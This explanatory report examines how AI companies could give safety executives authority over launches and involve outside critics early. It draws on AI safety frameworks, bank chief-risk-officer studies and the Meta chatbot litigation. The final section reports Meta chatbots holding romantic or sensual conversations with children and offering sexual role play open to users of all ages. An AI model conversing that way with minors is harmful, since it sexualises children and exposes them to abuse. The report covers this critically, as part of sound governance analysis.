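# Safety experts in senior leadership and outside critics early in AI product design

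## The two proposals and the reasons given for them

Two proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) companies safer would change who takes part in decisions about new products. The first is to give a safety specialist a place in senior management and real authority over launches. The second is to bring in independent critics while designers can still change the product. Both respond to a problem of incentives, since the people who decide whether an AI product is ready usually stand to gain from launching it.

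A safety executive is a senior manager whose main duty is preventing harm from the company's products or models, whatever the exact title. Outside critics may serve on an advisory council, a standing group that gives a company advice it may ignore. They may also work for an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Much of that testing is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A company can also ask individuals, such as a child psychologist or a security researcher, to comment on a design without joining a council or an evaluator.

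### From idea to launch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, alternating between training and tests until it meets their specification. Next, they build the model into a system, for instance by adding a chat interface and a filter that blocks harmful requests. They release the system to their own staff or to the public, and afterwards they monitor and update it. The stages overlap, and different companies may carry them out. A firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another developer's model has no part in training that model, so its early decisions concern what the chatbot is for and who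 will use it.

That technical sequence leaves out the idea and the announcement, which matter at least as much for the two proposals. Practice varies, but typically a product or research group proposes the idea, and senior management assigns people and computing power to it. Product managers, designers and engineers settle the design, including who the users are, what the system remembers about them, and which settings are on by default. Research leaders run the training. Safety and evaluation teams do much of the testing, sometimes with outside help. Senior executives and marketing staff pick the announcement date, and once customers and investors have heard it, a delay is embarrassing and expensive. The decision to release a model or feature, whether inside the company or to the public, comes last and generally belongs to the chief executive or someone close to them.

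At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the final steps follow a written procedure, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. This is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model risks it measures and what it will do when they reach set levels. Staff run automated tests on each model that the policy covers and compile the results into a report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and, if so, whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse the decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 refers to the same arrangement. The procedure covers only a short list of severe risks, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so it does not cover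 a chatbot's effect on a lonely user, however serious.

### Four kinds of power

"Authority over launches" can mean several things. A company may only inform people of a plan. It may consult them, hearing their opinion before the decision but remaining free to reject it. It may give them a budget to pay for tests, safeguards or engineers' time without asking the product's owner. Or it may let them veto a launch.

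At OpenAI, these powers are divided. A board committee has the right to information and can demand more. The Safety Advisory Group gives advice but has no power to "filibuster", since the company's leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate is responsible for funding safeguards. The board's power to reverse decisions is the closest thing to a veto, but the directors can use it only if they learn enough in time. A rule that nothing ships without a particular person's signature would instead put the burden on those who want to release a product.

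Such signatures are rare. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for describing how they make go/no-go decisions, though the reviewers often could not tell who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, scored highest, with 75% for a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties included approving decisions to train or deploy relevant models. But the reviewers could not establish whether this officer belonged to the "first line", which takes decisions, or the "second line", which advises and challenges those who do. The difference matters because an officer who makes the launch decision has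 a stake in defending it. These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

### Why a safety specialist should be an executive

Senior managers hear about a product while it is still being budgeted, but a specialist several levels down may not hear of it until an engineer wants approval within days. The journalist Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that OpenAI moved its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety in July 2026. The company's research chief, Mark Chen, argued that the change would give safety an earlier and more direct part in launch decisions.

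Seniority also lets a safety expert negotiate. A junior reviewer can only report a danger and hope that others act on it. An executive can propose that the company launch to adults first, or move ten engineers onto the safeguard and accept a later date, and can then answer to colleagues for the lost revenue. In these negotiations, people present sales forecasts as numbers but tend to describe harms as worries, so someone with standing has to make the two comparable. A chief risk officer also helps the board of directors by giving it a single person to hold accountable. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that many directors work part-time and depend on management for their information.

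The main objection to putting safety experts in senior leadership is that they come to adopt the company's priorities. They benefit from the company's success, work every day with the people whose plans they are supposed to question, and usually owe their jobs to the chief executive. OpenAI's reorganisation supports this objection as much as it supports the argument from timing, because the executive who now oversees safety also oversees the research whose results the company wants to release.

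One remedy is to change whom the safety executive answers to. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, proposes internal safety bodies that report directly to the board, outside the chief executive's direct control, on the model of independent government agencies. That would make it harder to dismiss safety officials for giving unwelcome advice. It might also reduce the early access that their senior rank was meant to provide, because a chief executive has little reason to invite someone who reports to the board to early planning meetings. The board can require the invitation, but it can't easily make the others speak candidly at the meeting.

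### Why critics should come from outside, and early

Outside critics do not receive a bonus when a product launches. Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight in other high-risk industries helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and they expect its absence from AI companies to matter more as competition intensifies.

Outside critics can offer knowledge as well as independence. Schuett and colleagues note that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most. A product team can't test for a harm that nobody on the team has thought of. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI safety debate can learn from the techlash* gives an example from social media, where early content-moderation teams did not always allow for cultural context and so enforced their rules both too much and too little. The article concludes that companies should include experts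 with this kind of knowledge in decision-making rather than only consult them, so the argument for outside knowledge is also partly about who has the power to make decisions.

The argument for asking early is that changes take less work then. Software engineers have long believed something similar about bugs, because a one-sentence mistake in the requirements can grow into hundreds of lines of wrong code. But in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced most citations for this belief to a 1981 textbook and related work, and found only nine sources based on data from real projects. They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. All 171 projects used the same development method, a product of the institute that employed two of the researchers,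 so the finding may not hold everywhere. Modern programming tools may explain part of the result, since they make code much easier to rework than it was in the 1970s.

How much this weakens the case for early criticism of AI products depends on what has to change. Rewriting a filter or a default setting is ordinary software work, and the study gives no reason to expect a large penalty for doing it late. Repeating months of pre-training because the data were unsuitable is different, and so is withdrawing a promise. Menzies and colleagues measured engineers' effort, and their data don't cover advertising already paid for, partners already under contract or an executive's public praise for the feature. The argument that early changes are cheaper would probably be stronger if it rested on commitments like these.

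The objections to outside critics are mostly practical. Review takes time, and companies are least willing to give it when a rival is ahead. Schuett and colleagues recall that after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Each outsider who sees an unannounced product could also leak it. A confidentiality agreement reduces that risk, but it also stops the critic from warning anyone else.

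The complaint that critics don't understand the product has some merit. A council that meets a few times a year and works from papers management has chosen will misjudge things that any engineer could have explained. The obvious answer is more access, and Anthropic has gone as far as hosting embedded evaluators, which are outside organizations whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems and employees. Most companies promise much less. OpenAI's two frameworks, for example, make the use of outside experts optional.

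Finally, a company may want the critics mainly for their names. Ethical commitments that serve as publicity are usually called "ethics washing", and a famous member makes a council look more impressive whether or not anyone reads its advice. A company could rebut the charge by promising to let outsiders publish what they find. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, and all twelve companies scored zero.

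### A worked example

A small calculation helps to show how timing and authority interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Let the value of a safety review be

V = p·d·a·(L − C) − R

where p is the chance that the product has a serious flaw, d the chance that the review detects it, a the chance that the company acts on the warning, L the loss if the flawed product ships, C the cost of the fix and R the cost of the review. The product p·d·a is the chance that the review leads to a repair. Each repair saves L − C, and the company pays R whatever happens.

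Suppose that p = 0.2, L = 100 and R = 1. Reviewers at the design stage see only plans, so they detect fewer flaws, but the company is still willing to listen and fixes are cheap. Reviewers just before launch can test a working product, but by then the company has announced a launch date, so it seldom acts on what they find, and fixes cost more.

| Review | d | a | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design stage | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 5.08 |
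| Before launch, advice only | 0.7 | 0.3 | 40 | 1.52 |
| Before launch, with authority | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40 | 6.56 |

For the design-stage review, the value is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 95 − 1 = 5.08. The late review detects far more but is worth less than a third as much. If its reviewers have the authority to make the company act nine times in ten, its value rises to 6.56, more than the early review's. The two are equal when a is about 0.72.

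Most of the late review's disadvantage in this example comes from the company's reluctance to act rather than the cost of late fixes. If the fix before launch costs 5 instead of 40, loosely following the software study, the advice-only review is worth 2.99, still well short of 5.08.

The formula can account for several of the objections. Delay and leaks raise R, and the design-stage review is no longer worthwhile when R passes 6.08, nor the late advisory one when R passes 2.52. Critics who don't understand the product have a lower d. They also raise false alarms, which the formula leaves out, so it overstates the value of reviewers with authority. A late veto is worthwhile only if the person who holds it is seldom wrong. Suppose that a review wrongly condemns one sound product in ten, and that the company then pays for a fix it did not need. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.1 × a × C. Subtracting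 it leaves the design-stage review at 4.76 and the authoritative late review at 3.68, so the design-stage review now ranks higher.

A company can also use both reviews. Again ignoring false alarms, adding the authoritative late review to the design-stage one contributes another 4.14, for a total of 9.22. This generously assumes that a flaw that remains after the first review is no harder than any other to detect in the second.

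### Setting up a board of outsiders

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council at a San Francisco conference on 26 March 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), the company hoped to get guidance on moral hazards without press scandals, employee protests or legal trouble. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members and promised four meetings, starting in April, and a published summary of the discussions. The members were to advise on questions such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias, as Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported. Thousands of employees published an open letter against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative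 Heritage Foundation, over what they called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views. Another, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The presence of a drone company's chief executive also revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. Because the dispute was about the council's membership, the episode is evidence about appointments but provides almost none about whether outside advice improves products.

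Contributors to Fortune (2022) concluded that a company should settle a review board's purpose, and its relation to the company, before appointing the board. Schuett and colleagues turned that general advice into five design choices. They define an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, whether its members are outsiders or employees. Their paper sets out options and reasons for them, with examples from existing boards, but does not measure results.

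The company must first choose the board's responsibilities. The board could advise the directors, oversee model releases and research publications, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Adding duties does not always make the company safer, because teams that rely on the board's risk assessments may do their own less thoroughly. This is dangerous when the board has time only for a quick check.

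Legally, an external board is either a separate entity with a contract or a group of individuals with contracts. It is more independent than an internal board and can bind the company by contract, but it takes longer to get information and learn how the company works. An internal board gets information easily, but senior management can disband it at will, and its members risk their careers when they object. According to the paper, few companies are likely to accept a strong external board because it would limit their power.

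They favour having a special committee choose the first members and the board choose new ones after that, since a company that keeps control of appointments can steer the board over time. Companies should not be able to remove members because of what they decide. Most of the boards they looked at had between 10 and 20 members. None of the external boards seemed to require full-time work, and the one at Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, held two official meetings a year. That may be enough for general advice, but it seems too little for examining a complicated product before launch.

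The fourth choice is how the board decides and whether its decisions bind the company. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency, and a high quorum makes inaction more likely. The paper, written in 2023, identifies only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and those powers covered decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, not product launches. Even then, a company that defies a binding decision faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. Boards without binding powers can still publish their advice or resign in protest.

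That leaves resources, meaning money, information and access to outside expertise. Meta's board had an annual budget of $20 million, which the company paid into a trust several years ahead so that it could not use each year's payment as leverage. Information is harder to protect. A company can withhold documents, deliver them late or bury the important page in a long file, even without intending harm. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise boards to build relationships with a few trusted employees and to check what management tells them against other sources, such as internal auditors. Both take time, which a part-time board has little of.

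## Chief risk officers in banks: the statistical evidence

Too few AI companies have given a safety specialist executive rank for anyone to compare their results yet. Banks can be compared because some had appointed a chief risk officer before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and others had not, and publicly traded banks publish their accounts.

A chief risk officer oversees every kind of risk a bank takes, including loans that borrowers may not repay and trades that may lose money. The post is fairly new. According to *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), the vast majority of banks before the financial crisis had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. According to *Be Careful What You Regulate* (UC Irvine, 2015), a summary of a talk by the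 sociologist Frank Dobbin, many commercial banks created the post of chief risk officer in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. By 2006, about one in eight of the 372 US banks that Aebi and colleagues examined had a risk officer on the executive board. These were mostly large banks, with average assets of $86 billion, compared with $8 billion for the rest.

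In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of what risk officers do, some aimed to be influential expert voices in important business decisions, while others tried to build risk measures into the way the bank managed performance. Consultants told Banking Dive, a trade publication, that a risk officer must be able to oppose senior management, but one conceded that the officer would not always win, so the role they describe carries a right to be consulted but no veto.

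Having a chief risk officer doesn't guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses. JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it suffered a $6 billion trading loss in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. But one bank's failure can't show whether risk officers help on average.

### Measuring a strong risk function

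In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected data by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) organised their risk management, and combined it into a single score, the risk management index. The index covers the chief risk officer's standing, such as whether he or she sits on the executive board, and the board committee that oversees risk, including its members' financial experience and how often it meets.

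The index is the first principal component of these variables, of which the final version has six. To compute it, a researcher puts the variables on a common scale, as z₁ to z₆, and forms a weighted sum:

S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆

The researcher then chooses the weights that make S vary as much as possible from bank to bank, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Variables that tend to rise and fall together get large weights. The calculation doesn't use losses, so nobody can tune the weights to produce a result. For the same reason, the index can't show whether the officer's rank or the committee's meetings accounted for any difference in losses.

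Banks that scored high in 2006 held fewer private-label mortgage-backed securities, the bundles of home loans at the centre of the crisis, and traded fewer off-balance-sheet derivatives. During 2007 and 2008 they had a smaller share of bad loans and lower downside risk. The final version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013, covers 1995 to 2010. Over that period, banks with higher scores later had a higher return on assets and lower tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days.

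Cautious banks may be more likely to choose strong risk officers, which makes it hard to isolate the officers' own effect. Suppose that half of all banks are cautious and lose 5% in a crisis, that the other half lose 15%, and that risk officers make no difference. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the others have a strong officer, banks with a strong officer lose 7% on average, compared with 13% for the rest. A researcher who could not observe caution would wrongly attribute the six-point difference to the officers.

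Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with this in several ways. They controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also used bank fixed effects, which means comparing each bank with itself in other years. In simplified form, the regression is

risk of bank i in year t = aᵢ + b × (earlier index score) + controls + error

where aᵢ is a constant for each bank. A lifelong habit of caution goes into aᵢ and can't distort b. A change of heart still can, for example when a new chief executive tightens lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

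They therefore also used the average change in other, similar banks' scores as an instrument, a variable that predicts a bank's own score but should not otherwise affect its risk. This assumes that banks copy one another's organisation for reasons unrelated to their own appetite for risk. The assumption is plausible, though a scare affecting a whole group of similar banks could lead them all to strengthen their controls and cut their risks at the same time. They also ran a model in which a bank's past risk could determine both its present risk and its present score. The evidence for a causal effect is fairly good for a study of this kind, but it concerns the whole package of controls.

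### Who the risk officer reports to

Aebi and colleagues recorded how each of 372 banks organised its risk management in 2006 and measured its share return from July 2007 to December 2008. The banks' shares lost 38% on average. Having a risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to the return.

For 85 mostly larger banks, they could also find out whether the officer reported to the board of directors or to the chief executive. The table gives their estimates for these banks, in percentage points. Each estimate controls for the other features and for measures such as the bank's size, capital and reliance on deposits. Return on equity is two years' profit as a share of the bank's equity at the end of 2006.

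| Feature in 2006 | Share return over 18 months | Return on equity, 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | +24.1 | +9.5 |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | −27.8 | −16.6 |
| Risk officer on the executive board | −4.0 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Board has a risk committee | −30.7 | −24.4 |
| Each meeting of that committee per year | +4.8 | +4.6 |

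The first two rows compare banks with those whose risk officer reported to neither, or that had none. The gap between them is very large, about 52 points of share return.

This evidence also rests on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The published t-statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 7 to 41 points for the gain and 0 to 55 for the loss. These are probably too narrow, because the usual formulas are unreliable with such small groups. If one of the seven banks did 70 points better than expected for an unrelated reason, it would raise the group's average by 10 points.

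Selection is a problem here too. Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused them. But they found no valid instrument, so they could not rule out that an unmeasured trait led some banks both to choose board reporting and to do better in the crisis. As a partial check, they controlled for each bank's share return in the 1998 financial crisis, because a lasting trait should have affected that return too. The reporting-line estimates hardly changed among the 75 banks old enough to be included.

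The committee figures suggest that how active a risk committee is matters more than whether a bank has one. Taken literally, the estimated effect on share returns was positive only for committees that met more than six times a year. The average committee met about four times.

Banks with a larger share of independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some of the regressions they did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed banks towards risks that shareholders liked at the time. They still recommend that the chief executive and the risk officer both report to the board, though they warn that this may reduce profits in normal years.

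### How a risk officer might increase risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks that appointed a chief risk officer then made more use of new, complex and untested derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate. Their data ran from 1995 to 2010 and, according to a summary by the software vendor Ncontracts (*3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail*, 2017), covered the 157 largest US banks.

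Pernell and colleagues propose two reasons, one of which is the officers' own aims. Earlier sociologists had found that compliance professionals tend to exaggerate the threat of government sanctions, which makes their companies more careful and their own departments larger. Risk officers, however, had been trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken, and from that point of view an unused margin of safety wastes shareholders' money. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said that risk officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the allowable limit.

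The appointment may also have made everyone else at the bank less careful. Psychologists call it moral licensing when people who have done something good feel freer to misbehave afterwards. Pernell and colleagues apply the idea to organisations. In their account, managers take the appointment of a risk officer as proof that the bank is prudent, and police their own trades less closely. This can happen even if the risk officer is competent. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, compared the outcome to making a pyromaniac the fire warden, but that comparison fits only the first explanation.

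The rise in derivatives is compatible with both explanations, and showing that managers relaxed would require evidence about the managers themselves. Dobbin added in a talk at UC Irvine that chief executives with large shareholdings, and large institutional investors, held risk officers back. This slightly favours the first explanation, because it fits an account in which the officers were pressing for more risk and people with money at stake resisted.

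Selection could work in the opposite direction. A bank that already plans to expand its derivatives business has good reason to hire someone who understands derivatives, and that plan could explain both the appointment and the trading.

### What happened when the law required the post

The best way to avoid selection bias is to study banks that were required to appoint a chief risk officer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, led to rules that required a risk committee at listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets and a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion. The officer had to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for risk committees to $50 billion.

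Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used these rules as a natural experiment, with data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to create the post with banks of similar legal standing that already had it, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at newly compliant banks) − (change at banks that already complied)

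Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis or other parts of the Act, cancels out. The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

After the law, risk fell in both groups, but it fell less at the banks that had to appoint a risk officer. The difference was statistically significant and equalled 23% of the typical bank's risk, but it is weak evidence that the appointments made banks riskier. Of the 23 banks large enough for the rule, 19 already had a risk officer, so only four had to appoint one. Risk at the 19 had also risen more sharply during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer significant. The mandated appointments also had no significant effect on derivatives trading, although the estimate was positive, as Pernell and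 colleagues would predict.

The test of risk committees was larger, comparing 14 newly compliant banks with 38 others, and the committees did not reduce share-price risk. A separate comparison of banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold also showed no reduction. Only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold, too few to repeat that comparison for risk officers. In the journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024) concluded that they had no evidence of a causal effect from either requirement, though the four banks in the risk officer test were probably too few to show one.

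Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* suggests two explanations. Banks may have filled the post without giving it any power, or closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less of it and others to take more. According to the same paper, the average number of times the word "risk" appeared in banks' annual filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but this had nothing to do with the new requirements.

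### Whether all of this can be true

Most of the disagreement can be explained because the studies compare different things. Pernell and colleagues, like Balasubramanyan and colleagues, asked what happens when a bank creates the post. Ellul and Yerramilli asked how strong the risk function was. They counted chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with company-wide duties as risk officers, so by 2008 every bank in their sample had one, and the differences in their index came from rank, experience and activity. Appointing a risk officer could therefore have no effect on average, or even do some harm, while appointing one with real power reduced losses.

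The findings on derivatives are harder to reconcile. Ellul and Yerramilli found less derivatives trading at banks with strong risk functions, whereas Pernell and colleagues found more use of new derivatives after banks appointed a risk officer. Both findings would make sense if weak officers encouraged the trades, or failed to stop them, and strong ones reduced them. No study here tests that directly. The two groups may also have counted different contracts, and a derivative can protect a bank against a loss as well as expose it to one.

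The evidence that a strong risk function reduces losses seems reasonably good. The evidence for having the chief risk officer report to the board is suggestive, since the estimated effects are large but come from 13 banks. There is no good evidence that the chief risk officer title alone reduces risk. Moral licensing remains a hypothesis, but guarding against it takes little effort.

### From banks to AI companies

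The conflict of interest is much the same in banking and AI. A risk officer and an AI safety executive both question colleagues whose success depends on doing more business, and both can hold an impressive title without the power to stop anything. The bank results give some support to the proposal, described earlier, that internal safety bodies should answer to the board, provided the directors want to hear about the danger. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, but much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who own no shares in the company, so its directors may have less reason to listen.

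Moral licensing could occur in any company that appoints a specialist. Product managers may test less thoroughly because they expect the safety team to find the problems. A company could check this by counting the flaws that product teams find themselves before and after the appointment. The risk officers' habit of working up to the limit may also appear at AI companies, where an executive whose job is to get models released could come to treat the distance to a safety framework's thresholds as room to use.

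Measurement carries over much less well to AI companies. Accountants record a bank's losses every quarter, and investors revalue its shares every day. There is no comparable figure for how close an AI model came to helping someone build a weapon, and a company with no disasters may have been careful or lucky. Bank examiners also have the legal power to demand documents and order changes, so a bank's risk officer has an ally whom an AI safety executive may lack. These examiners are a possible model for embedded evaluators.

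Researchers could follow 157 banks for sixteen years, but the review of AI safety frameworks described earlier covered only twelve companies. If six of those had a powerful safety executive and six did not, the two groups would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant on an ordinary test. For bank shares in the crisis, that would have meant a gap of 46 points, nearly twice the estimated benefit of having the chief risk officer report to the board. A single company's reorganisation, such as OpenAI's in July 2026, has no comparison group. For AI companies, the useful evidence is therefore mostly about what the safety specialist objected to and whether the company went ahead anyway, which banks' annual reports leave out.

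## Meta's chatbot rules and the staff who approved or opposed them

Safety specialists' objections rarely become public. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a partial exception, because journalists obtained its chatbot rules and a lawsuit exposed some of the arguments about the product. Meta's reviewers approved a rule that let chatbots flirt with children. Its child safety staff objected to the companion chatbots and lost at least one important argument.

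### What the standards allowed

Reuters described the rules in August 2025, in an article that Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It defined the behaviour that employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots, including Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

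The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's looks, and one example involved an eight-year-old. They prohibited a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable or describing sexual acts to a child during role play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

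Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which Meta confirmed was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies already prohibited content that sexualises children, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged. It also declined to release the new version, so outsiders could not check the changes.

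### Objections to the companion chatbots

Meta released its companion chatbots, AI characters that a user can treat as a friend or romantic partner, in early 2024. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained internal emails and messages about the chatbots for a lawsuit against Meta. These documents became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters reported on them in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), published by DZRH News.

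In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them, because such characters sexualise minors.

The next month, an employee reported that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought that the chatbots should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with under-18 characters. So he seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis on the point they had raised. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he also wanted the rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed, and Meta to present them in terms of choice and "non-censorship".

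Safety staff lost most clearly on parental controls. In March 2024, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected the controls and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a "Mark decision".

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought its approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that teenagers might use them mainly for sexual conversation, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

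Reuters concluded that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to the companions despite the warnings, which is probably right, but the evidence is indirect. The documents cited in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote, and the "Mark decision" is one employee's account of what some managers said he had decided. Managers sometimes use a chief executive's name to end an argument. The state also chose which documents to cite. Stone accused it of "cherry-picking" and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and under-18 romantic characters for adults. His answer is fair on those two points but doesn't address the parental controls or the romance chatbots for teenagers.

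The messages also make it harder to believe that the rule in the standards was simply an error. If Meta was building romance chatbots for under-18s in March 2024, a rule allowing romantic conversations with teenagers fitted the plan. The example with the eight-year-old may well have been a mistake, since none of the messages Reuters quoted suggests that anyone wanted a chatbot to flirt with a child that young.

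Meta's chatbots exceeded even the limits that Zuckerberg reportedly supported. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters among the chatbots, and sexual role play that was open to users of all ages. Sinha and Davis had warned about this and had apparently persuaded the company's top leadership.

At least one outside critic wrote to Zuckerberg before the companions came out. Senator Edward J. Markey sent him a letter about AI chatbots in September 2023, according to a later letter from Markey's office. A senator can attract attention, but Markey had no part in Meta's decisions.

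### The lawsuit and the current rules

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the companions existed, mainly over Facebook and Instagram. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. Meta's lawyers had argued that the company repeatedly warned the public that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026).

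A second trial, without a jury, ended on 6 August with the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. Only a few paragraphs of the judgment deal with chatbots, and they don't address who at Meta approved the rules. Biedscheid noted that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended, even though it had spent much of the trial explaining how often adolescents get around its safety tools. He thought Meta should have expected the misuse.

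He ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. The limit attributed to Zuckerberg was narrower, covering explicit conversations and perhaps only younger teenagers. Meta must also stop adults from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor, which is close to what Davis had wanted in January 2024.

The order may take a long time to have any effect. It covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the measures, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expected the appeal to take months or years, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta's obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal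 if the company pays a bond.

Later that month, Meta agreed to pay a coalition of other states up to $17 billion in a separate case about Facebook and Instagram. The settlement would bring in an independent auditor with wide access to information and the right to talk to the states' attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). A federal judge still had to approve the settlement when the parties announced it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

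In January 2026, days before the first trial, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters in all its apps worldwide. The suspension also applies to people who say they are adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software identifies as likely teenagers, according to The Hans India's *Meta Pauses AI Character Access for Teens Ahead of New Safety Update*. Meta promised a new version that would focus on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, but gave no release date. The suspension appears to be still in force.

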